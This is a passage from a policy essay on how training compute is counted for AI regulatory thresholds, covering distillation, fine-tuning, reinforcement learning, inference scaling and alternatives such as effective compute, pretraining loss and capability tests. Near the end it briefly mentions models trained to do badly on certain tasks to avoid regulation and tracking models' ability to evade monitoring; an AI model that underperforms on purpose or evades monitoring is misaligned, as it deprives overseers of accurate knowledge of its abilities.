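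The case against including the teacher's training is that every student's total would include the same operations. With ten students, the totals would together include 3.6 × 10^26 FLOP for the teacher's training, ten times what the chips performed. This would badly distort an estimate of all the training a company has done, but it matters less for a threshold, because regulators compare each model's total with the threshold separately.

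A more serious objection is that an inclusive total can greatly overstate a small student's ability. If the same teacher wrote a trillion tokens for a student with 1 billion parameters, the student's own training would take 6 × 10^21 FLOP, but its inclusive total would be about 3.7 × 10^25 FLOP, well above the European threshold. The student's developer may also be unable to find out how much compute another company used to train the teacher.

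The Commission's position isn't fully consistent. Merging and distillation both pass on ability from existing models, but the Commission counts the earlier training only for merging. It also lists distillation among the techniques that make it hard to say where one model ends and another begins, and it treats a developer's later work as part of the same model. If a company distils its own model, the student might therefore have the same legal status as the teacher, even though the company may leave the teacher's training out of the student's total. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025), a post on the law-firm blog Technology's Legal Edge, similarly interprets the guidelines to mean that smaller variants of a general-purpose model remain general-purpose models.

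*Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) proposes a much more inclusive definition as part of a plan to cap training at 10^27 FLOP. The definition covers every computation whose result could have changed the model's output, including the training of its teachers and of their teachers. Tracing back through earlier computations stops where a person significantly changed the material. The total includes each computation only once, so it would be 9 × 10^24 FLOP for the merged model described earlier.

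Aguirre largely agrees with the Commission on discarded experiments, and leaves out trials that people reject on their own judgement. Neither exemption would clearly apply if software trained 20 versions of a model and automatically kept the best. All 20 would count under Aguirre's definition, because a different result in any of them could have changed which version was kept.

An inclusive definition suits a cap better than a reporting threshold. A cap is meant to prevent very powerful models, so missing a source of ability is worse than counting too much compute. Under a reporting threshold, the same definition would cover many weak student models. The definition would also be impossible to apply exactly to models trained on web pages, since nobody can trace every AI model that helped write those pages.

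### When another company modifies the model

Companies often fine-tune models that others have released. The Commission generally considers such a company the provider of the modified model, with legal duties of its own, only if the modification uses more than a third of the compute used to train the original. This is an indicative rule. The underlying test is whether the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk.

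The limit is a proportion because training on the same text takes more operations in a larger model. If a company trains all the parameters in the ordinary way, its training and the original training both take six operations per parameter per token, so the number of parameters cancels out. The company then becomes the provider if it uses more than a third as many tokens as the original developer did.

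If the company can't find out or estimate the original total, the limit is a third of the relevant threshold. That is 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP for a model with systemic risk and 3.3 × 10^22 for other general-purpose models. This creates an odd incentive to modify large models whose totals are known. Meta published a total of 3.8 × 10^25 for Llama 3.1 405B, so a company could add 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, more than the European threshold itself, without passing the one-third limit. If the total were unknown, the limit would be about a quarter as high.

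The one-third rule also leaves a gap just below the threshold. Suppose one company trains a model with 9 × 10^24 FLOP and another adds 2 × 10^24. The total is 1.1 × 10^25, but the second company added only 22% of the original compute, so it isn't the model's provider. The first company used less than 10^25. Neither company seems to have the duties that would apply if one of them had done all the training.

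According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a company that becomes a provider by modifying a model has to document only its changes and the new training data. But if the original model posed systemic risk, the modified one does too, and the company must notify the Commission and manage that risk.

SB 53 has no one-third rule. A fine-tuned model's total includes the original training run, but the law defines a "frontier developer" by the computing power that the person "has used, or intends to use". A start-up that uses 10^25 operations to fine-tune another company's frontier model therefore probably doesn't become a frontier developer.

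Pistillo and Villalobos suggested that, under President Biden's executive order, fine-tuning should count towards the total only if it used more than 15% of the pretraining compute. They took a 2% fall in loss as the smallest reliable improvement, which requires 14.4% more compute under the scaling formula they use (0.98^(−1/0.15) = 1.144). By the same formula, a third more compute reduces loss by about 4%. But fine-tuning can matter at much lower levels, and they mention a method that greatly improved performance on some tasks with only 0.1–1% of the pretraining compute.

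### What an operation in reinforcement learning buys

In pretraining, a model gets a correction at every token, whereas in reinforcement learning it may write a very long solution and then learn only whether the answer was right. If a task takes a million tokens and ends in success or failure, each attempt gives the model at most one bit of information. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* estimates that, on such tasks, an operation in reinforcement learning yields roughly a millionth as much information as one in pretraining.

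Information isn't the same as ability, though. Learning which of two long proofs is correct may help a mathematician more than a million facts about word order. Ord's *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* therefore compares benchmark scores of OpenAI's reasoning models, which write out long chains of reasoning before answering. A 10,000-fold increase in reinforcement learning raised scores about as much as a 100-fold increase in the compute used to answer. A forum version of the essay, *How well does RL scale*, combines this with earlier estimates for pretraining and concludes that reinforcement learning would have to grow about a million-fold to match a 100-fold increase in pretraining, or a thousandfold for every tenfold increase.

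How much an operation in reinforcement learning is worth, relative to one in pretraining, depends on how much of each the model has already had. In the worked example, increasing pretraining tenfold would take an extra 5.4 × 10^25 FLOP. Getting the same gain from reinforcement learning would take a thousandfold increase, from 4 × 10^24 to 4 × 10^27 FLOP, so each added operation would be worth about 1/74 of one in pretraining. If the model had started with only 4 × 10^20 FLOP of reinforcement learning, a thousandfold increase would take only 4 × 10^23 FLOP, and each added operation would be worth about 135 in pretraining.

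Both values are far outside the factor of 3.6 from Apple's demonstration. They depend on a ratio that comes from a few OpenAI models and may not hold over such a wide range. Companies also have strong reasons to find more efficient methods. But the calculation shows how reinforcement learning could bring large gains with little compute at first and require much more compute to improve a model later.

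*The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) describes how the returns diminish within a single run. For a fixed model and set of tasks, it uses this formula:

gain in pass rate = (A − R) ÷ (1 + (M ÷ C)^B)

R is the pass rate at the start, A is the ceiling, C is the compute used so far, M is the compute at which the model has made half its possible gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises. If the pass rate starts at 30%, the ceiling is 60% and B is 1, the pass rate is 45% when C equals M, 57% at ten times that compute and just under 60% at a hundred times. The first tenfold increase adds 12 percentage points and the second adds about 2.

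Some flattening is inevitable because no pass rate can exceed 100%. A ceiling below 100% is more informative, because it means more of the same training won't solve the remaining tasks. A better starting model or method might raise the ceiling.

The starting model also affects how well reinforcement learning works. *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2025) studied reinforcement learning on mathematics in models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. Larger models learned more efficiently, although the advantage levelled off above 32 billion. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026), which uses chess to study the question, cites theoretical work that partly explains why pretraining matters. Reinforcement learning strengthens good answers that the model already has some chance of producing, so a model that never produces one has nothing to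 learn from. Compute that achieves a lot after good pretraining can therefore achieve almost nothing without it.

### Computing at the time of use

A model can also improve its answers by using more compute after training, for example by reasoning at greater length or by writing many answers and choosing the best. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, argues that this could break regulation by training compute. A model trained with 10^24 FLOP might use 10,000 times the usual compute on each task and perform like one trained with about 10^27. This estimate uses a rule of thumb that each tenfold increase in compute at the time of use is worth about a fivefold (10^0.7) increase in pretraining compute (24 + 0.7 × 4 = 26.8). The model's training total would still be a tenth of the European threshold.

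Clock rate has a similar limitation, because a slow computer that runs all night can do more than a fast one that runs for an hour. But extra time doesn't help equally with every task. Ord expects the largest gains on work that takes people a long time or has answers that a computer can check, such as mathematics and programming. Many methods also reached a limit beyond which more computing didn't help. Ord noted that companies were rapidly raising these limits, and that OpenAI's o3 had used 10,000 times as much compute as the company's smallest reasoning model.

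One reason to doubt that developers would use this method to avoid regulation is that it makes every use of the model more expensive, as Pistillo and Villalobos point out. They estimate that a model trained with 10^24 FLOP normally needs about 10^11 FLOP when it is used, roughly enough to write one token, and that using 1,000 times as much could make it match a model trained with 10^26 FLOP. The developer would save about 10^26 FLOP in training but use an extra 10^14 FLOP for each token of the answer, so the saving would be gone after a trillion tokens. If 100 million users each received 1,000 tokens a day, that would take ten days.

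This reply is weaker for a developer or user who needs only a few valuable answers. Someone who wants help with one cyberattack can use thousands of times the usual amount of compute on it. Ord expected such uses on a few important tasks to be the first threat to the thresholds.

Pistillo and Villalobos propose converting unusually high compute at the time of use into an equivalent amount of training compute and adding it to the total. Under this rule, the 10^24 model would count as a 10^26 model when run with 1,000 times the normal compute. Ord objects that the total would then depend on how people use a model as well as on the model itself, so the same model could be over the threshold for one customer and under it for another.

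Ord suggests a second threshold instead, perhaps 10^24 FLOP, for models whose post-training prepares them to benefit from long reasoning. The rule would still apply to the model, but regulators would have to decide which kinds of post-training qualify, and Ord acknowledges that the boundary would be less clear.

Developers can also use long reasoning to produce better training material, and then the European total includes the compute spent on that reasoning. Ord's example is AlphaGo Zero, a program for the board game Go from the AI company DeepMind. It played 25,000 games against itself, searching many moves ahead, and then trained to predict the moves the search had favoured. The improved program played more games, and the cycle repeated.

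The total for such a process depends on whether the developer keeps training the same model. Suppose each of ten rounds takes 10^24 FLOP to generate text and 2 × 10^24 to train on it. If every round continues training the same model, the total is 3 × 10^25. If each round trains a new model from scratch on its predecessor's text, the last model's total is 3 × 10^24, because its developer may leave out the training of the earlier ones. The Commission could close this gap by treating all ten models as versions of one model.

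## How well does the count track what models can do?

A compute threshold works only if models above it are generally more capable than models below it. Heim and Koessler think the link between compute and capability is strong enough to use compute as a first filter. Hooker (2024), in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, argues that the link is too uncertain, and changes too fast, for a fixed threshold to work. Researchers have since measured how much of a model's ability comes from compute and how much from its developer's methods, and their results support part of each argument.

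### The case for a first filter

Heim and Koessler connect compute to risk in three steps. More training compute lowers a model's loss, and a lower loss usually goes with greater ability. Greater ability raises risk, because a model that programs well can also help with hacking, and because people rely more on models that work well. They call compute a crude proxy for ability and an "even cruder proxy" for risk.

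They still prefer training compute to other measures for deciding which models to examine first. It can be measured in advance and checked by outsiders, and it is hard to manipulate because a developer who uses less generally gets a weaker model. It is also proportional to cost, so a high threshold spares small companies.

In Heim and Koessler's scheme, crossing the threshold alerts regulators to a model early and obliges its developer to study the risks properly. Tests of the model then determine which safety measures it needs. Regulators may impose precautions before the tests if they can lift those precautions afterwards. The scheme tolerates harmless models crossing the threshold, because their developers only have to do some extra testing. Dangerous models below the threshold are a bigger problem, because nobody has to test them. Heim and Koessler expect that some models trained with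 little compute will be dangerous, and rely partly on other laws to deal with them.

Their own figures show how a compute threshold could miss a capable model. They recommend counting only pretraining, because fine-tuning usually added about 1% to the total when they wrote. But they also cite estimates that improvements after pretraining can help as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute. A developer might use 10^25 FLOP for pretraining and 10^23 for later stages, and get a model as good as one made with 5 × 10^25 to 2 × 10^26 FLOP of pretraining alone.

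### The case against a fixed number

Hooker, a computer scientist, points to small models that beat much larger ones. Llama 3 8B easily outperforms Falcon 180B, and Aya 23 8B outperforms BLOOM 176B, though it has only 4.5% as many parameters. On the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of openly available models, a growing number of models with more than 13 billion parameters scored below the best smaller model.

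These comparisons exaggerate the problem somewhat, because they compare parameters, and compute also depends on the amount of training data. Meta trained Llama 3 8B on about 15 trillion tokens, while Falcon 180B's developer used 3.5 trillion. The six-operation rule gives about 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP for Llama and 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP for Falcon. Llama therefore had less than a twentieth of Falcon's parameters but about a fifth of its compute. Llama still performed better, which one would not have predicted from the operation counts.

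Hooker attributes such results partly to cleaner training text, which lets a model learn as much from fewer tokens, and partly to better methods after pretraining. Hooker also doubts that anyone can predict which abilities will appear at a given amount of compute. Forecasts of performance on particular tasks have a poor record, so there is little basis for placing the danger at 10^25 operations rather than 10^24, and none of the policies came with a justification for its number. Some harms, such as toxic text and leaks of memorised data, increase with model size but already occur far below the thresholds. When Hooker wrote, no deployed model had reached the American threshold.

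Heim and Koessler reply that the essay lacks nuance about the purpose of thresholds and describes the existing laws inaccurately. Their reply fairly answers the complaint that compute can't measure risk, because a threshold used as a filter only has to pick out models for closer scrutiny. It is less convincing on the complaint that models below the threshold keep getting better, since those models don't get that scrutiny.

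### Models trained by the same recipe

Developers improved their methods while they were increasing compute, so a chart of ability against compute can't settle the dispute. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) notes that compute and "time horizon" both grew at constant rates from 2019 to 2025. Time horizon is the length of task an AI system can complete, measured by how long the task takes people. The forum post *10x more training compute = 5x greater task length (kind of)* warns that better methods explain an unknown part of the pattern in its title. Qwen2 72B took about as much compute to train as GPT-3.5 but can complete much longer tasks.

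Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, separated the two influences. They first needed a scale for ability that covers many years, since early models score near zero on hard tests and later models score near 100% on easy ones. They combined 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 tests, using this formula:

score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−α × (C − D)))

C is the model's capability, D is the test's difficulty, and α sets how steeply scores rise with capability. A model scores 50% when C equals D. For WinoGrande, a test of common sense, the researchers set D to 0 and α to 1. GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60, so the formula predicts a score of 83% on that test.

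They then took three families of Meta models (LLaMA, LLaMA 2 and LLaMA 3.1), each with four models that Meta trained by the same recipe. Within a family, differences in capability should therefore come from training compute, F. The researchers fitted the formula

C = k × ln F + b

where b reflects the quality of the methods and k is how much compute helps. The average k was 0.168, so a tenfold increase in compute adds 0.39 to capability. GPT-5 is 1.05 above GPT-4, a gain that would take about 500 times as much compute with unchanged methods.

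This supports Heim and Koessler's claim that compute tracks ability for a given architecture and training algorithm. But the evidence comes from twelve models by one company, and k ranges from 0.12 to 0.20 across the families.

Ranking models by compute can fail even within a single company when the training recipe changes. GPT-4.5, OpenAI's largest model when it came out in February 2025, has a capability of 2.09, while o3-mini, a small model released a month earlier, reaches 2.29 when it reasons at length. By the formula, that lead corresponds to a 3.3-fold increase in compute, although o3-mini almost certainly took far less compute to train. Similarly, three versions of Claude Sonnet with nearly the same pretraining loss scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's capability index, according to oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026).

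### Models from different developers

Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, compared the scores of 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025 on MMLU-Pro, the test of knowledge and reasoning that Nvidia used for its 4-bit model. They estimated how much of each score came from training compute, the release period and the developer, and attributed the rest to the individual model. Ten times as much compute multiplied the odds of a right answer by about 2.2, enough to raise a score from 50% to 69%.

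Compute explained 32% of the differences in scores, and the developer explained about 14%. Nearly half of the variation was specific to individual models. Compute's share was low partly because 770 of the 809 models came from only 211 base models, and the researchers usually assigned a fine-tuned version the same training compute as its base. Compute therefore couldn't explain differences between those versions. Among models from ten major developers, which are more relevant to the laws, compute explained 45%.

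Some developers got much more out of each operation than others. DeepSeek got 2.3 times as much as a typical small developer, and Microsoft got 61 times as much. Part of Microsoft's lead probably comes from training its small Phi models on text written by larger models, whose compute isn't in the totals. The estimates for OpenAI and Anthropic are about 10 times and 9 times, but they are too imprecise to rule out that these developers had no advantage.

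Efficiency also varied among models by the same developer. A model at the 90th percentile of efficiency got 41 times as much out of its compute as one at the 10th percentile. Scores rise slowly with compute, so a factor of 41 corresponds to only the difference between a score of about 35% and one of about 65%. On a test of difficult mathematics, the factor was 186, which supports Hooker's doubts about predicting particular abilities from compute.

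Compute matters more when models are far apart in size. A model at the 95th percentile of compute used 1,321 times as much as one at the 5th, a much wider gap than the factors of 41 and 61. Mertens and colleagues attribute to compute 77% of the score of Llama 2 70B, the best model in their first period, and 88% of the score of GPT-4.5, the best in their last. These figures help explain why the best model of 2025 beat the best model of 2023, but they don't show that the best model in a given year is the one with the most compute.

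The figure for GPT-4.5 also depends on an outside estimate that training took 4 × 10^27 FLOP, forty times the American threshold. The researchers measured progress in log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of right to wrong answers. The log-odds rose by 2.5 between the two models, but the extra compute alone should have raised them by 2.9, so the researchers judged GPT-4.5 inefficient by OpenAI's standards. If the estimate is ten times too high, the expected rise from compute falls to 2.1, and much of the apparent inefficiency disappears. When the researchers repeated the analysis without the models whose compute totals came from this source, compute was still the main reason for progress at the frontier.

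A regulator mostly has to compare models near the threshold. Between 10^25 and 10^27 FLOP, compute differs by at most a factor of 100, so a 41-fold or 61-fold difference in efficiency can easily make the model with less compute the more capable one. Compute also seems to help less among the larger models of major developers. Ten times as much compute multiplied the odds of a right answer by 1.6 for these models and by 3.0 for the developers' smaller ones, although each group had only 61 models.

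### What a year of better methods does

Comparing models from different years is harder still, because developers keep finding ways to reach the same ability with fewer operations. Ho and colleagues estimated the rate from how fast b rose among the most capable models, which was 0.297 a year. The compute needed for a given capability therefore fell each year by a factor of

e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168) ≈ 6.

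The range is wide, from 1 (no gain) to 50, mainly because k is uncertain. The LLaMA 2 models imply a factor of about 4 and the LLaMA 3.1 models about 20, though the researchers are suspicious of the second figure. Mertens and colleagues found that improvements shared by all developers produced a total gain of a factor of 7.5 between early 2023 and late 2024, or a factor of about 3.5 a year.

The table shows what each rate would do to a result that takes 10^26 FLOP today.

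| Yearly gain | Basis | FLOP needed after one year | FLOP needed after two years | Time until 10^25 FLOP is enough |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ho and colleagues, lowest | 10^26 | 10^26 | never |
| 3.5 | Mertens and colleagues, shared methods only | 2.9 × 10^25 | 8.2 × 10^24 | 22 months |
| 6 | Ho and colleagues, central | 1.7 × 10^25 | 2.8 × 10^24 | 15 months |
| 20 | Ho and colleagues, LLaMA 3.1 | 5 × 10^24 | 2.5 × 10^23 | 9 months |
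| 50 | Ho and colleagues, highest | 2 × 10^24 | 4 × 10^22 | 7 months |

At the central rate, two years after a model is trained at the Californian threshold, a developer could match it with less than a third of the compute set by the European threshold. The number of operations needed to match a given model falls each year by a larger factor than the G4's 3.6-fold advantage per clock tick.

A yearly average is a poor guide to the difference between any two particular models, though. A rate of sixfold a year implies only a 2.1-fold gain over the five months between Llama 3.1 405B and DeepSeek-V3, but DeepSeek-V3 performed better with less than an eleventh of the operations. Much of that gap probably reflects Meta's choice of a dense model rather than progress during those months.

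The rate may also depend on the size of the run, as it did for Transformers and LSTMs. Davidson (2026) notes in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* that many improvements help more in larger runs. Tests on small models may therefore understate the gains near the legal thresholds.

Progress seems to have sped up as well. Ho and colleagues found that the capability of the best models rose almost twice as fast after April 2024 as before. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) reports that OpenAI's pretraining loss has fallen about seven times as fast since early 2026 as it did from 2022 to 2025. Larger runs may explain part of both changes, but a yearly factor based on older models could now be too low.

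### Frontier models below the American threshold

In a December 2026 announcement quoted by backslashN, Anthropic disclosed that most of that year's Claude models, including some at the frontier, took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, and many took considerably less. Kaplan credits better algorithms with most of the growth in models' abilities in recent years.

Anthropic didn't publish an accounting method with the figure. It said that post-training counts, but didn't explain how it treats synthetic data, recomputation or the training of teacher models. Those choices could decide whether a model close to the threshold exceeds it. If the simple rule gives 9 × 10^25 FLOP, counting every executed operation could give about 1.3 × 10^26, using the factor of 1.45 from the Llama example. The choices matter less for models trained with far less than 10^26 FLOP.

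Leaving out the compute used to train a teacher model could make a larger difference. In a reply to backslashN's post, Vladimir_Nesov suggests that Claude Opus 4.8 may have learned partly from the larger Mythos 5. If so, the compute used to train Mythos 5 contributed to Opus 4.8's ability but might not be counted in Opus 4.8's total.

The same reply includes a guess that puts Anthropic's strongest models, Mythos and Fable, above 10^26, probably along with Opus 5.5, and Opus 4.5 to 4.8 below. If that is right, the count still ranks most of one company's models from one year roughly by ability, as Heim and Koessler would expect. But some frontier models would fall below the threshold, which would support Hooker's objection to a fixed number. The ranking may also have an exception, since Nesov thinks Opus 5.0 may have taken less compute than the older Opus 4.8.

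Nesov also guesses that Fable 5.0 took 3 × 10^26 FLOP and that newer methods are about three times as efficient. If both guesses are right, a developer using those methods could train an equally capable model with 10^26 FLOP, which is not above California's threshold.

Low totals don't mean that a company needs little computing power, because finding better methods takes many experiments. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model in which

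software progress ∝ (research labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45.

Doubling the compute for experiments while keeping labour constant would speed up progress by 37%. Most of this compute doesn't count towards any model's legal total, at least in Europe. A company with many chips can therefore make its models more capable while their training totals stay the same.

### Capable models missed and ordinary ones caught

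Better methods let capable models stay below a fixed threshold, while growing budgets push ordinary models above it. Llama 3.1 405B, trained with 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, illustrates both errors. If the compute needed for a given capability falls sixfold each year, a developer in December 2026 could match that model with about 5 × 10^23 FLOP, a twentieth of the European threshold. The Commission would presume that the old model poses systemic risk but not the new one, although the two would be equally capable.

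*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts how many models would exceed each threshold. Its ranges for 2028 should contain the true number 90% of the time.

| Threshold | April 2025 | End of 2026, median forecast | End of 2028, range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 FLOP | about 30 | 77 | 103–306 |
| 10^26 FLOP | 2 | 24 | 45–148 |

The forecast for 10^26 looks too high so far. In 2026, Crowell & Moring estimated the count at only a handful of models, and the Anthropic disclosure suggests that outsiders had mistakenly placed some Claude models above the threshold. The forecast for 10^25 is harder to check. Bertuzzi reported in April 2026 that tens of models would probably pass that threshold within months, which is compatible with the forecast of 77 but also with a much lower number.

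Overestimates of compute make outside counts too high, while undocumented models make them too low. Epoch AI expects its projections to miss more models as a threshold falls further behind the frontier, because smaller models get less attention and documentation.

Kumar and Manning also forecast how many new models each year will come within a factor of ten of the largest training run to date. They expect that number to stay almost constant, at 14 to 16 a year until 2028, while the number of new models above 10^25 rises every year. A growing share of the models above the European threshold would therefore have used less than a tenth of the compute of the largest run.

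For a single model, wrongly including an ordinary one probably does less harm than missing a capable one. The developer of an ordinary model has to assess it and report on it, and in Europe can ask the Commission to lift the classification. If the threshold misses a capable model, its users and the public may learn about a dangerous ability only after someone has misused it. The European Commission can designate such a model if it notices it, but the American states have no equivalent power. This is a reason to set a low threshold with light initial duties, which fits Heim and Koessler's idea of a filter. But regulators have limited staff, and Epoch AI warns that a fixed threshold will eventually cover a large number of models.

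Lowering the American threshold from 10^26 to 10^25 FLOP, as Anthropic recommends, would raise the number of models above it at the end of 2026 from 24 to 77, according to Kumar and Manning's median estimates. But if the compute needed to match a given model falls sixfold each year, by about March 2028 a developer could match a model that takes 10^26 FLOP today without exceeding even the lower threshold.

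## Which other measures could correct or replace it?

If the compute needed to match a given model keeps falling sixfold a year, any threshold set at a fixed number of operations will be out of date within a few years. Lawmakers could keep lowering the threshold, correct the operation count, measure the finished model, or look at the company that trained it.

A replacement should be at least as simple as the FLOP total, known at least as early, and at least as easy for outsiders to verify. These are the criteria in California's yearly review of SB 53. A replacement should also be hard to manipulate and mean the same thing across number formats and architectures.

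### Correcting the count

The simplest correction is to weight each operation by its number of bits, as the US export rule for chips does. For training runs, though, this undervalues low-precision arithmetic and makes a threshold easy to evade. It also doesn't correct for differences between architectures.

Effective compute is more ambitious, because it tries to correct for architecture, precision and training methods at once. It is the number of operations that an older reference method would need for the same result:

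effective compute = training compute × (operations the reference method needs ÷ operations the new method needs)

If a mixture-of-experts model takes 5 × 10^24 FLOP to train and a dense reference model would need seven times as much to match it, the mixture-of-experts model's effective compute is 3.5 × 10^25 FLOP. That is above the European threshold of 10^25 FLOP, although the compute actually used is only half the threshold.

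A model's effective compute depends heavily on the reference methods and on how fast methods are estimated to have improved since. Suppose a law sets a limit of 10^26 effective FLOP, measured against the methods of December 2024, and a developer trains a model with 5 × 10^24 FLOP in December 2026. If methods improved 3.5-fold a year, the model's effective compute is about 6 × 10^25 FLOP. If they improved sixfold a year, it is 1.8 × 10^26, and if 20-fold, 2 × 10^27. Researchers have published all three rates, and the law would apply to the model under the two higher ones.

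A developer could measure its own improvement by training small models with the reference method and the new one, but it would then have to extrapolate to full size, where the ratio may be different, as it was for Transformers and LSTMs. A developer who wanted a low total could tune the reference runs more carefully, which would make the new method look less efficient. Outsiders would need to see training methods that companies keep secret to check the result.

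Test scores offer a way to estimate effective compute without these extra runs. Ho and colleagues' formula for capability, C = k × ln F + b, gives

effective compute = F × e^((b − b₀) ÷ k) = e^((C − b₀) ÷ k)

where F is the actual training compute and b₀ is the quality of the reference methods. F doesn't appear in the last expression, so effective compute calculated this way is only a test score on a different scale, and nobody can know it before the model exists. The new scale also magnifies uncertainty. GPT-5's lead of 1.05 over GPT-4 corresponds to 190 times as much effective compute if k is 0.20, and 6,300 times as much if k is 0.12. Both values of k come from families of Meta models.

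Standardised chip-hours are much easier to check. Each of the two 90-day runs on 20,000 H100s takes 43.2 million H100-hours, whichever number format the developer uses. The developer knows this figure when it books the chips, and a company that rents them out can confirm it without learning anything about the model. The vetoed SB 1047 would have placed duties on companies that rent out chips as well as on developers, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*.

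Chip-hours are a poor guide to a model's ability, though. A developer with better software gets more training out of the same hours, and regulators would need agreed ratios for converting hours on one chip into hours on another. The measure doesn't correct for architecture either. Llama 3.1 405B took 30.84 million H100-hours. DeepSeek-V3, whose base model beat Llama's on most tests, took about 2.8 million hours on the similar H800, according to DeepSeek's technical report.

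Cost has similar strengths and weaknesses. Besides its $100 million test for new models, the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* had a test for fine-tuned models, which it covered only if the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million. The bill calculated that cost using the average market price of cloud computing when fine-tuning began. Using a market price kept companies with their own cheap chips from reporting a lower cost, and fixing the date let developers budget in advance.

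However, a fixed cost limit exempts larger training runs as computing gets cheaper. At $2 per H100-hour and 40% utilisation, $10 million buys about 7 × 10^24 FLOP at 16 bits. If the hourly price halves, it buys 1.4 × 10^25. SB 1047 would also have raised the dollar amounts with inflation. The limit should instead cover smaller runs each year, because training methods are improving.

### Pretraining loss

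On 22 November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed comparing models by their pretraining loss, which developers measure before reinforcement learning. Pachocki expresses it as perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the loss. As Kaplan describes the plan, companies would agree on a series of limits, defined partly by loss. Before training past any of these limits, a company would have to show a specified amount of progress in understanding and monitoring how its models behave.

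OpenAI has tracked its models' loss since at least 2019, according to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026). Since GPT-3.5, it has measured the loss on internal code that it keeps out of training. GPT-3.5's loss was about 0.99, so it typically gave the correct token a probability of 37%. OpenAI's models began to solve open mathematical problems when the loss fell to about 0.76, or a probability of 47%.

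Unlike the operation count, loss measures how well pretraining worked. If 4-bit training fails, the loss is high however many operations the chips performed. If a mixture of experts learns more per operation than a dense model, its loss is lower for the same number of operations. Developers can forecast the loss from smaller runs and measure it throughout the large one, so they can stop training when the loss reaches a limit.

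*OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a commentator from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. The commentator considers loss "directionally much better than just compute" because much of the recent acceleration in AI research seems to come from using compute more efficiently.

Comparing different companies' models by loss is difficult, partly because the companies split text into tokens differently. Suppose one model divides a file into 1,000 tokens and has an average loss of 0.90, while another divides it into 800 tokens and has an average loss of 1.10. The first model has the lower loss per token, but its total loss on the file is 900, compared with 880 for the second, so the second model predicted the file slightly better. Dividing each total by the number of characters instead of tokens solves this problem.

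It doesn't solve the problem that companies test their models on different texts. OpenAI and Anthropic each use their own private code, so Kaplan considers only the slopes of their curves comparable. An independent body could keep a secret text for testing every company's models, but it would need access to each model before reinforcement learning. OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, named no outside verifier when they backed limits on 30 November.

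Kaplan also objects that loss misses what a model gains from reinforcement learning. The table gives four of Kaplan's examples, as oaoage lists them.

| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Score on Anthropic's capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit at a loss of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, although o3 scores 12 points higher. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had similar losses, but their scores also differ by up to ten points. In this respect, loss is worse than the legal FLOP total, which at least counts the operations used for reinforcement learning.

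Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* estimated how much progress would continue under a limit on loss. Among open-weight reasoning models whose base models had the same perplexity, scores on Epoch AI's capability index rose 52% as fast as those of the best open-weight models (95% confidence interval 35–75%). The result was similar whether Ivanov measured perplexity on code, web text or other pretraining data.

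If the estimate holds for the leading companies, a limit on loss could at most cut the pace of progress by about half. Ivanov doubts that the estimate transfers reliably, especially if companies respond to a limit by putting more effort into other methods. Kaplan expects them to expand reinforcement learning in response, which "may be a more dangerous path".

Companies could also manipulate the loss. Kaplan warns that altering the training process or the test format can change it. For example, a company could leave most code out of pretraining and teach it later. The model's loss on code would still be high when measured, but the finished model could program well.

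Regulators also can't tell from loss alone where to set a limit. Mowshowitz quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, as saying that nobody predicted which abilities would appear at which loss. OpenAI can link a loss of 0.76 to open mathematical problems only because it has already trained such models. Hooker made the same objection to the 10^25 FLOP threshold.

### Testing what the model can do

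Capability tests reflect the effects of pretraining, reinforcement learning and distillation, and they don't depend on the number format. They are the most direct way to compare a mixture-of-experts model with a dense one, as long as both can be given the same tests.

The main disadvantage of capability tests is that nobody can test a model before it exists. The score also depends on how the tester uses the model. A reasoning model may do much better with more time or better tools, so the law would have to specify both. A developer who wanted to avoid regulation could submit a weaker version for testing or train the model to do badly on certain tasks.

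A legal limit based on a single score would also treat similar models differently. On Anthropic's index, GPT-4.5 scores 137 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet 140, so a limit of 138 would cover only the Claude model. The same three-point gap separates Claude 3.5 and 3.6 Sonnet. An average can also hide a specific danger, such as skill at hacking in an otherwise ordinary model.

According to oaoage, Anthropic plans to track models' overall ability, their ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, the company also promises to let evaluators from several outside organisations work inside it, with access comparable to that of its own risk assessors. This would make it harder to hide a model's abilities. Inspecting a company this way takes far more work than checking a FLOP total, so regulators need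 some way to choose which companies to examine.

### Regulating the company

A law could classify developers by revenue, research spending or funds raised, instead of classifying each model. These figures are available before a training run starts, and auditors already know how to check most of them. They also don't depend on a model's architecture or number format.

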